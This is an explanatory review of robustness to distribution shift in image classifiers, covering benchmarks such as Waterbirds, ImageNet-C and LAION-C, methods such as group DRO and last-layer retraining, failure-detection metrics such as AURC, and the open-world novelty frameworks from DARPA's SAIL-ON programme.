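Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to measure errors of this kind. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land.

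Suppose a classifier meets 1,000 new birds in roughly these proportions:

| Group | Birds | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 730 | 723 | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | 220 | 211 | 96% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The classifier gets 972 birds right, so its average accuracy is 97.2%. Its accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst group, is 60%. The average barely reflects this group, since it would still be 96.6% if the classifier got every waterbird on land wrong. If the four groups were equally common, its average accuracy would be only about 84%.

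The actual results were very close to these. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. It classified every training picture correctly. It had therefore fitted the 56 exceptions without learning a rule that carried over to new waterbirds on land.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Pasted birds are artificial, but a similar failure had already appeared in ordinary photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses what to include. The dataset has 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal, such as coyotes and bobcats, from 20 places in the American Southwest.

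In one study, a network trained on images from ten places had an error rate of 19.1% on images from the same places on other days and 41.0% on images from nine new places. The region and the species stayed the same, and the mix of classes was similar.

Cropping the pictures to show just the animal reduced the error rates to 8.1% at old places and 19.6% at new ones. The network still made 2.4 times as many errors at new places, so the wider background cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera angle also differ between places, and a cropped box still includes some scenery.

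*Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) reports that models trained at one set of locations still do poorly at others, although broadly pretrained models without such training did about as well as the best purpose-trained one.

### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, examined another possible shortcut. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the type of image network that includes AlexNet and ResNet. They used an algorithm to make pictures of objects from one class with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and tested people and networks on 1,280 of these pictures. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with only 22.1% of a ResNet-50's.

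Texture alone may be enough to classify ImageNet photographs. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, included the right label in its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs under almost every distortion they tried, except blurring.

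It is less clear that the preference for shape caused this improvement. Geirhos and colleagues had also trained a network on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned it on ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues found it more accurate than the standard network on both drawings and damaged photographs. Yet it chose the shape in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 21.4% for the standard network.

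In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also dispute the original finding. They point out that the algorithm spread the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat, which gave texture an advantage. Participants chose their answers by clicking on outline icons, which may have favoured shape. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. With texture smoothed away, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts such as ears and wheels. People kept 76% with the 6 × 6 grid.

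Their comparison has a weakness too, because the treatments were not equally strong. By the paper's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling with the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape, so the 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable. The two papers also address different questions. A network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still need the local shapes in an ordinary photograph. The comparison between networks is more reliable, since each one received the same pictures. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy with the finer grid, so the training, rather than the type of network, caused much of the weakness on shuffled pictures.

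### Three image sets

Three collections became standard tests of accuracy under changed attributes. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by damaging photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is kept apart from training. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of images of artworks and toys. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes, following randomly chosen instructions.

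| Image set | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather or digital damage: 15 types, each at five strengths | The underlying photograph |
| ImageNet-R | The medium: 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and so on | The class, one of 200 from ImageNet |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint, in 50,000 photographs | The class, for the 113 classes shared with ImageNet |

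ImageNet-C has the best controls, since every damaged picture has an undamaged original. Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet. For a damage type $c$ at strengths $s = 1$ to 5, the corruption error of network $f$ is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over the 15 types was 100% for AlexNet, by definition, and 76.7% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on undamaged photographs (23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet), so its lower average may not mean that it is more robust.

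A second measure therefore counts only the rise in errors. Suppose an old network's error rate goes from 40% on clear photographs to 70% in fog, and a new one's goes from 24% to 56%. The new network's corruption error is 56/70, or 80%. But its errors rose by 32 points, compared with 30 for the old one, so its relative corruption error is 107%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet, accuracy on damaged pictures improved, but the loss of accuracy caused by the damage did not shrink.

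Performance dropped more on the other two sets. On the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary photographs and 63.9% on the artworks and toys. ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only, so most of these styles were new to the network. On ObjectNet, the performance of leading networks from 2012 to 2018 dropped by 40–45%. Some of that drop may not be due to the three controlled attributes, because the photographs also show different objects in different homes.

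Hendrycks and colleagues also built a set of shopfront images from Google's street photographs to test one changed attribute at a time. Changing the year or the camera had little effect. Changing the location from North America to France roughly doubled error rates, and none of the training methods they tried helped much. Several of those methods had helped with ImageNet-R, so robustness to one attribute is a poor predictor of robustness to another.

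### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. They call it group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's settings, $P_g$ for the examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss. On Waterbirds, the four groups are the combinations of bird type and background. A shortcut that lowers the loss on the 3,498 images of landbirds on land no longer improves the training objective if it raises the loss on the 56 images of waterbirds on land.

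Switching abruptly from one worst group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and adjusts it gradually. In a simplified form, each round multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose four groups start with weights of 25% each and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than would be used in practice, the new weights are 17%, 17%, 25% and 41%. The network's next adjustment then depends most on the group with the largest loss.

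With standard settings, group DRO often achieved little. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare, worst-group accuracy for hair colour was 41.1% with or without it. A large network can fit every training picture, including the rare ones. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting every training picture, either by strongly penalizing large weights or by ending training early. The network then gets some pictures wrong, and the training method affects which ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training led to errors on many of the rare birds and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6%.

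Small groups still did worse on new pictures than on training pictures, so a further correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of pictures in the group. With $C = 2$, the value that worked best, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%.

Sampling equally often from each group is simpler than group DRO and achieves most of the same gain on Waterbirds. With each method at its best settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On a language task, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO did much better.

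The main limitation is that somebody must know which attribute is misleading and label it in every training picture. The labels can be rough. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the person's sex with whether they wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. But lipstick is closely related to the attribute it replaced, and the experiment does not address misleading attributes that nobody has thought of.

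### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, on the assumption that ordinary training taught it the wrong features. Kirichenko and colleagues questioned this assumption. The last layer only weights the features and adds them up, so the network may give a wrong answer either because it lacks a feature for the bird or because the last layer gives that feature too little weight.

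To find out, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and then tested them on birds against plain grey:

| Training pictures with matching background | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The training images for the network in the last row included no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The network did very badly on these combinations, but when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained without the misleading link between bird and background. It had learned the features of the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

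Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's logits roughly equal the logits for the bird alone plus those for the background alone. Suppose a positive total means "waterbird", and that a duck contributes +2 and a forest −3. The total for a duck in a forest is −1, so the network misclassifies it as a landbird. On a grey background, only the duck's +2 counts, so the network correctly classifies it as a waterbird.

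They therefore propose deep feature reweighting, which trains the network in the ordinary way, then replaces the last layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The background does not predict the label in that set, so giving it weight no longer lowers the loss. If the forest's contribution shrinks to −0.5, the duck in the forest scores +1.5 and is classified correctly. Only the small set needs background labels, and retraining takes minutes.

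On Waterbirds, it matched or beat group DRO:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Ordinary training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The results on birds may not generalise, because the networks had been trained on ImageNet before they saw Waterbirds and may have learned the features of birds there. Barbu and colleagues mention that ImageNet overlaps with the collection that supplied the birds. The pictures of digits and vehicles are a better test, since those networks started from scratch. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. At 100%, it could not do so for cars and trucks, although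 it did well when simpler objects replaced them. A few exceptions in the training data therefore seem to help a network learn a difficult feature, even when it gets similar exceptions wrong afterwards.

Texture is also harder to correct by retraining only the last layer. Retraining that layer on the repainted photographs raised the share of shape choices from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81.4% from training the whole network on them. In tests on medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that retraining the last layer can improve accuracy in the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading correlations.

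Both remedies lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds. Out of 1,000 birds in the training proportions, Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary network would get about 981 right and their retrained one about 942. Where ducks do stay on water, the background is useful evidence, and ignoring it causes about 39 more mistakes. The case for robustness therefore depends on expecting the proportions to change or judging errors in the rare group to be worse. A doctor has good reason to make that judgement about a rare group of patients. Ignoring an attribute is also a disadvantage if it later begins to matter, as colour did on the repainted Monopoly board.

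### Effective robustness

A network that does better on changed pictures may simply be a better network. ObjectNet scores rose from 2012 to 2018 along with ImageNet scores, though the gap between them stayed large. To separate the two kinds of progress, researchers plot many ordinary networks by their accuracy on familiar and changed pictures and fit a curve $\beta$ through the points. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is its distance above that curve:

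$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)$$

If ordinary networks with 92% accuracy on photographs average 36% on drawings, a network that scores 92% on photographs and 47% on drawings has an effective robustness of 11 points. A network that reaches 47% on drawings only because its accuracy on photographs has also risen may have no effective robustness.

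Hendrycks and colleagues found a gain of about this size on ImageNet-R. Their plain ResNet-50 was 92.1% accurate on photographs and 36.1% accurate on the renditions. They trained another ResNet-50 with two methods that distort the training pictures. AugMix combines simple operations such as shifting the picture or reducing its colours, and DeepAugment passes the picture through a second network with randomly altered settings. This ResNet-50 was 92.0% accurate on photographs and 46.8% accurate on the renditions. Based on their accuracy on photographs, the two would have been expected to do almost equally well on the renditions. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled photographs raised accuracy on the renditions by only 1.1 points.

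The simple difference between the two accuracies is a worse measure. In the same experiment, a network trained to resist adversarial attacks had the smallest difference, 43.5 points, but was also the least accurate on both photographs and renditions.

Accuracy on familiar pictures can completely fail to predict accuracy on changed ones when the familiar pictures contain a shortcut. On Waterbirds, group DRO and last-layer retraining both had lower average accuracy than ordinary training but much higher accuracy in the worst group. A network can raise its average accuracy by relying more on the background, but this makes it less accurate on pictures where the background doesn't match the bird. A curve fitted only to networks that use the shortcut would therefore not predict how well a network performs without it.

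A changed test set can also be misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how other researchers tried to rebuild ImageNet's test set by the original procedure and found that accuracy was 11–14% lower on the new one. A later analysis found biases in how the new pictures had been selected, and estimated that without these biases the drop would be only 3.6%.

### Newer tests

By 2025, ImageNet-C had become too easy to separate the best models. It also had a second problem. Blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C*, so a model trained on web images has probably seen such damage already. A high score may therefore reflect that experience rather than the ability to handle new kinds of damage, which ImageNet-C was designed to test.

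Their replacement uses six distortions that are rare even online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures. Another covers it with stickers, and a third redraws it in bent vertical lines. The others add geometric shapes, digital glitches or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion has five levels of strength. The task is to choose among 16 broad classes such as "dog" or "boat".

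Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models. Many scored similarly on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but very differently on LAION-C. One large model correctly classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs, 88.2% of those with the checkerboard, 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of those with stickers. Further training on these exact distortions raised its accuracy to 80.6% on the mosaics and 67.4% on the photographs with stickers. The distorted pictures had therefore kept enough information to identify many more of the objects, although Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model used shortcuts of its own.

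They also tested 19 people, who had two and a half seconds to look at each picture. The best models clearly beat the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. On the other three distortions the results were close, and people did better on the strongest vertical lines. This is a large change from the late 2010s, when people were far ahead on distorted pictures. Li and colleagues chose the best model and the best person separately for every condition, so the results don't compare a single model with a single person throughout. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

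People and models with similar accuracy tended to make different mistakes. Their agreement scores ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that a person and a model fail on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues think that the models use many cues, very probably including the background. LAION-C would not reliably reveal reliance on the background, because it distorts ImageNet photographs in which most objects are still in their usual surroundings.

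## The view that a system should catch its own errors, whatever caused them

Robust training reduces mistakes on changed pictures, but it does not show which of the remaining answers are wrong. Even the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on distorted pictures misnamed more than half of the renditions in ImageNet-R. Advocates of failure detection therefore consider first the person who relies on the answer. A farmer whose camera reports "cow" is correctly informed even if the cow is on a beach, but is misled if the camera reports "horse" for a cow in an ordinary field. On this view, a detector should accept the first answer and reject the second, even though the first picture is the unusual one.

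Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that most papers on OOD detection give catching wrong answers as their purpose but test whether the detector can pick out images from another source. In that test, a detector earns credit for accepting a familiar photograph even if the classifier has misnamed it. Jaeger and colleagues want researchers to count silent failures, which are wrong answers that a system gives without warning. Robustness prevents some of these, and a detector has to catch the rest.

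### A definition that depends on the model

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, turn this into a definition. For a classifier $f$ and a picture $x$ whose true class is $y$, the right decision is

$$z = \begin{cases} +1 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 \text{ (reject)} & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

The true class may be missing from the classifier's list. The detector never sees $y$ and has to predict $z$ from a score and a threshold, as before. For the classifier of cows and horses, the definition gives these decisions:

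| Picture | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: cow in a green field | "Cow": accept | "Horse": reject |
| Changed: cow on a beach | "Cow": accept | "Horse": reject |
| New class: zebra | Cannot happen | "Horse": reject |

Researchers disagreed earlier about whether a system should flag the cow on the beach. Under this view, it should do so only if its classifier gets the picture wrong. Averly and Chao treat the two fixed policies as special cases. Rejecting every changed picture makes sense only if the classifier gets all of them wrong, and accepting every one makes sense only if it gets all of them right.

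Real classifiers do neither, and they differ from each other. Averly and Chao compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of the pictures correctly and CLIP 60.6%, so at least 24 in 100 are acceptable for CLIP but not for the ResNet-50. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet, the ResNet-50 classified 72.4% correctly and CLIP 59.5%, so at least about 13 in 100 are acceptable for the ResNet-50 but not for CLIP. A single list of "out-of-distribution" pictures therefore could not be right for both models.

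Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose nearly the same definition under the name "out-of-model-scope" detection. They argue that it avoids an arbitrary choice about where the training distribution ends. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Nobody can say at which step the images leave the training distribution, but anyone with the labels can check whether the network classified each image correctly. Some ambiguity remains, since they also question whether one of the brightest images still shows a dog.

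Another drawback of using correctness as the standard is that it counts lucky guesses. A classifier that calls everything "cow" is right about the cow on the beach. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for a stricter rule, under which an aircraft's landing system discards a prediction if the internal features that the network's output has been shown to rely on are missing. That rule could reject a lucky guess. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) stay closer to Guérin and colleagues' meaning and judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

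### Risk and coverage

A system can avoid all errors by rejecting everything, so a fair measure has to record how often it answers as well as how often it is wrong. Coverage is the share of pictures it accepts, and risk is the share of accepted pictures that it gets wrong. Suppose the cow-and-horse classifier receives ten pictures, ranked here from the highest confidence score to the lowest:

| Rank | Picture | Answer | Risk if the system accepts down to here |
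|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cow in a field | Right | 0% |
| 2 | Horse in a field | Right | 0% |
| 3 | Cow on a beach | Right | 0% |
| 4 | Zebra in a field | Wrong | 25% |
| 5 | Horse in a field | Right | 20% |
| 6 | Cow in fog | Right | 17% |
| 7 | Cow in a field | Right | 14% |
| 8 | Horse in a field | Wrong | 25% |
| 9 | Drawing of a horse | Right | 22% |
| 10 | Horse on a beach | Wrong | 30% |

A threshold just below the seventh picture's score gives a coverage of 70% and a risk of 14%. Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, the AURC, summarizes the curve in one number, where lower is better. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) computes it as the failure rate among the $r$ highest-scoring decisions, averaged over every $r$ from 1 to $n$. Here, that is the average of the last column, 15.3%.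 It would be 6.5% if the three wrong answers had the lowest scores, and a random order would give 30% on average.

On the same ten pictures, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject the zebra, the drawing, the two beach pictures and the cow in fog. The classifier misnamed one of the remaining five, the horse in eighth place, so the risk is 20% at a coverage of 50%. A perfect failure detector would do better, accepting seven pictures with no errors.

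Jaeger and colleagues recommend the AURC because it reflects the classifier's accuracy as well as how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A failure-detection AUROC measures only the ranking, so a method can raise it by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes are easy to spot.

Two years later, however, Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, found in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that the AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence mistakes. In the example, moving the zebra from fourth place to first raises the AURC from 15.3% to 33.7%, which is worse than a random order, although right answers still outrank wrong ones in 13 of 21 pairs. Their replacement, the AUGRC, always divides the number of accepted errors by all ten pictures instead of by the number accepted. The same move raises it only from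 11% to 14%, still better than the 16.5% expected from a random order. Changing the measure altered the ranking of confidence scores on five of the six datasets they tried, so older rankings based on the AURC need some caution.

### Newer detectors against the softmax score

Jaeger and colleagues used the AURC to compare methods from four research fields that had rarely tested against each other. They trained classifiers on six image collections, including camera-trap animals and tissue samples. Their test images covered ordinary familiar images, damaged images, unfamiliar kinds within a known class (such as a new breed) and new classes. On everything except new classes, the best or nearly best score was the maximum softmax probability, either in its plain form or averaged over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. The following AURCs are for one network trained on CIFAR-100,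 a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Test images | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Familiar classes, damaged images | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 31.2% | 31.8% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 32.1% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 53.3% | 54.4% |

Methods designed for OOD detection did best overall on distant new classes, although the maximum logit was not always the best method there, for example on the house numbers. Their advantage mostly disappeared for new classes close to the known ones.

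A possible reason lies in how the scores are calculated. Many ordinary mistakes are close decisions between two known classes. If a horse half hidden behind a cow gets logits of 9 for "horse", 8.5 for "cow" and 1 for "sheep", its maximum logit is as high as a clear horse's, but its softmax probability is only 62%, so only the softmax score catches the mistake. The zebra from earlier has a low maximum logit but a high softmax probability, so only the maximum logit catches that one.

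Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can worsen softmax's results. With the usual 32-bit numbers, a computer rounds very high probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For one large network on CIFAR-10, this lowered the failure-detection AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%. Some reports of poor softmax results may therefore be due to the number format.

Averly and Chao ran a similar comparison with six ImageNet classifiers and five detection scores. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified familiar photographs. Softmax was the best score at rejecting misclassified familiar photographs for every classifier, and it was generally the best on changed pictures. No score was consistently best on new classes. Even softmax accepted 62% of the misclassified familiar photographs with the ResNet-50, compared with 71% for the maximum logit and 75% for the energy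 score.

Which detector does better also depends on how the threshold is set. OOD studies usually require a detector to accept 95% of all photographs of familiar classes, including misclassified ones, which tend to have low scores and so lower the threshold. With this threshold, softmax wrongly accepted 84.5% of the new-class pictures on the hard ImageNet split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and the maximum logit accepted 83.8%. When the threshold was based only on correctly classified photographs, softmax did better, accepting 65.2% compared with 69.4% for the maximum logit.

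Averly and Chao also report that wrong answers on changed pictures are easier to separate from right ones when the classifier is more accurate on those pictures. They see this as a link between robustness and detection, but their measure exaggerates the link. They use an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the detector accepts. A more accurate classifier raises the first share even if the detector accepts pictures at random.

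Guérin and colleagues used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. They tested it in 54 scenarios, pairing each of two networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar images that contained new classes, changed images or adversarial attacks. Even in the 18 scenarios with new classes, where every unfamiliar image is an error, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. The errors it missed were mistakes on familiar images. With changed images and attacks, it missed more errors and also discarded many correct answers.

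Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and got different rankings depending on whether they scored them on detecting unfamiliar images or errors. Yang and colleagues list this study among four that found no benefit from newer detectors in catching failures. That summary fits Jaeger and colleagues' study better than this one, which found that the benefits of ReAct, a 2021 method that caps unusually strong features, were clearest when monitors were scored on detecting errors.

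### Rejecting errors and finding new classes

A classifier with a fixed list of classes gets every picture of a new class wrong, so a failure detector groups zebras with badly lit horses. This is enough to protect the farmer, but not to improve the classifier. According to Yang and colleagues, failure detection serves safety, while new-class detection serves data collection and continual learning, in which a system keeps adding classes. If a camera rejects 950 pictures of cows and horses at dusk and 50 pictures of zebras, someone who checks 100 of the rejected pictures at random will find only about five zebras.

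The confidence score is little help in telling ambiguous inputs from those that belong to new classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) separate uncertainty about which known label applies from uncertainty about whether any of them does. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is reasonably unsure about them. When the researchers used the classifier's uncertainty to distinguish these photographs from pictures of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%.

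Defenders of failure detection answer that rejection and discovery are separate jobs. The system has to reject a wrong answer, whatever its cause, before anyone acts on it. A person or another program can search the rejected images for new classes later. Jaeger and colleagues ask researchers to state which job a method is for and to test it on that job. In their own study, they allow for discovery by leaving out ordinary mistakes on familiar images when they score new classes.

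The answer works only for pictures that reach the pile. If the classifier confidently calls a zebra a horse, the picture will usually pass the softmax threshold, so the farmer gets a wrong label and the later search doesn't include it. It may therefore be better to compute both kinds of score from the start. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses one score to judge whether a picture is familiar and another to judge whether its label is right, and accepts the picture only if both scores pass their thresholds. Such a system could also record which threshold a rejected picture failed.

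For an ImageNet classifier, adding a distance-based score to softmax lowered the AURC from 9.8% to 7.7% when the new classes in the test were distant from the known ones, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% when they were close. These figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage, chosen on the test images themselves. In a fairer trial, the researchers chose the thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the new classes, then tested it with handwritten digits. F1 was 26.0% with both scores, 24.4% with softmax alone and 24.9% with the other score alone.

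## The view that novelty depends on the task and the action

Failure detection counts every wrong label as a failure, but some wrong labels do no harm. If a farmer uses the camera only to count grazing animals and order hay, a zebra reported as a horse hardly changes the order. If a vet uses the same report to choose a dose of medicine, the mistake could be serious. Theorists of open-world novelty therefore ask what a system is for and which actions it can take before they decide whether a change matters. They mostly study agents, programs that choose actions, such as moves in a board game. An attribute that never affected an agent's best action can begin to affect it, as colour did on the repainted Monopoly board.

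### The SAIL-ON programme

Much of this work came from a single research programme. DARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the US military, invited proposals for it in March 2019. The call, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". DARPA acknowledged that open-set methods could detect letters among pictures of digits, or animal species missing from the training set, but objected that they did not cover changes in the environment, the task or the goals.

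*Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain*, a slide presentation by Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022), gives a military example. A fighter jet has to attack an ammunition store defended by a missile site, and the jet's map of risky areas assumes a certain missile range. If the real range is longer, a route that looks safe on the map is dangerous, even though no new kind of object has appeared.

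The programme ran until 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten teams built agents and six built the tests, which included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition. In earlier research, the same people had often designed both the agent and the surprises. SAIL-ON kept the two groups apart so that the agents' designers could not prepare for particular changes.

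At first the teams sorted changes into class, representation and attribute novelty. Kejriwal and Thomas quote the definition of class novelty as the introduction of "previously unseen classes of objects or entities", such as a new kind of building beside Monopoly's houses and hotels. Representation novelty is a change in "how entities and features are specified", such as turning the Angry Birds screen upside down. They explain attribute novelty in their own words as a change in an attribute of a class of objects, and give the lime-green Boardwalk as an example.

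The border between classes and attributes was already unclear. Kejriwal and Thomas count an extra die in Monopoly as a class novelty, although the game already has dice. They also count a loaded die as a class novelty, while admitting that it may not belong to an unseen class. Calling the loading a changed attribute would be at least as natural. They say the distinction makes little practical difference.

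The final scheme sorts changes by the part of the world they affect. Holder and colleagues illustrate its eight types with chess:

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | The board has more columns |
| | Agents | The opponent uses a new opening |
| | Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
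| | Interactions | A piece that captures another also leaves the board |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| | Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| | Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Each type covers "new classes, attributes, or representations" of the thing in question, so a new class of object and a new colour for a familiar object are both object novelties. The programme called the scheme a hierarchy, but Chadwick and colleagues note that the later types are not necessarily harder to detect or handle.

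Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, turned these descriptions into formal tests. They exclude new objects of an existing type, so an ordinary third die would not count as an object novelty by itself. They also require relevance, meaning that the changed property must affect what actions are possible, how the world develops or how players score. Colour in Monopoly meets this requirement because permission to build depends on it. Both repaintings of the board would therefore count as novelties, though only one changes the best strategy. A further measure is needed to tell when a change in a relevant attribute actually matters.

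### World, observation and agent novelty

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, supply such a measure. They separate the world from what the sensors deliver and from what the agent makes of it. Let $E_t$ be the collection of all the world states that the agent has met up to time $t$, whether or not it remembers them. A new state $\check{w}$ is a world novelty if

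$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w$$

Here $D_w$ measures how dissimilar two states are for the task, and $\delta_w$ is the largest dissimilarity the task allows. The formula tests whether even the most similar past state differs by more than $\delta_w$.

For a camera that identifies species, a cow on a beach might have a dissimilarity of 0.1 from the nearest earlier cow, and a zebra 0.6 from the nearest horse. With a threshold of 0.3, only the zebra is novel. For a camera that watches for escaped livestock, the beach matters more than the species, so the same photograph of the cow might score 0.9 and count as novel. Two different states can even have a dissimilarity of zero if their differences don't matter for the task.

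Observation novelty uses the same comparison after the world has passed through the sensors, with its own dissimilarity measure and threshold. Agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match its input to anything it knows, or marks the input as new. The three can occur separately, as they would for the species camera:

| Situation | World | Observation | Agent | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera rejects a zebra in full view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous |
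| The camera calls that zebra a horse | Yes | Yes | No | Ignored |
| A zebra is so far away that it looks like a horse | Yes | No | No | Imperceptible |
| A transmission fault garbles a picture of a familiar cow, and the camera rejects it | No | Yes | Yes | Faux |

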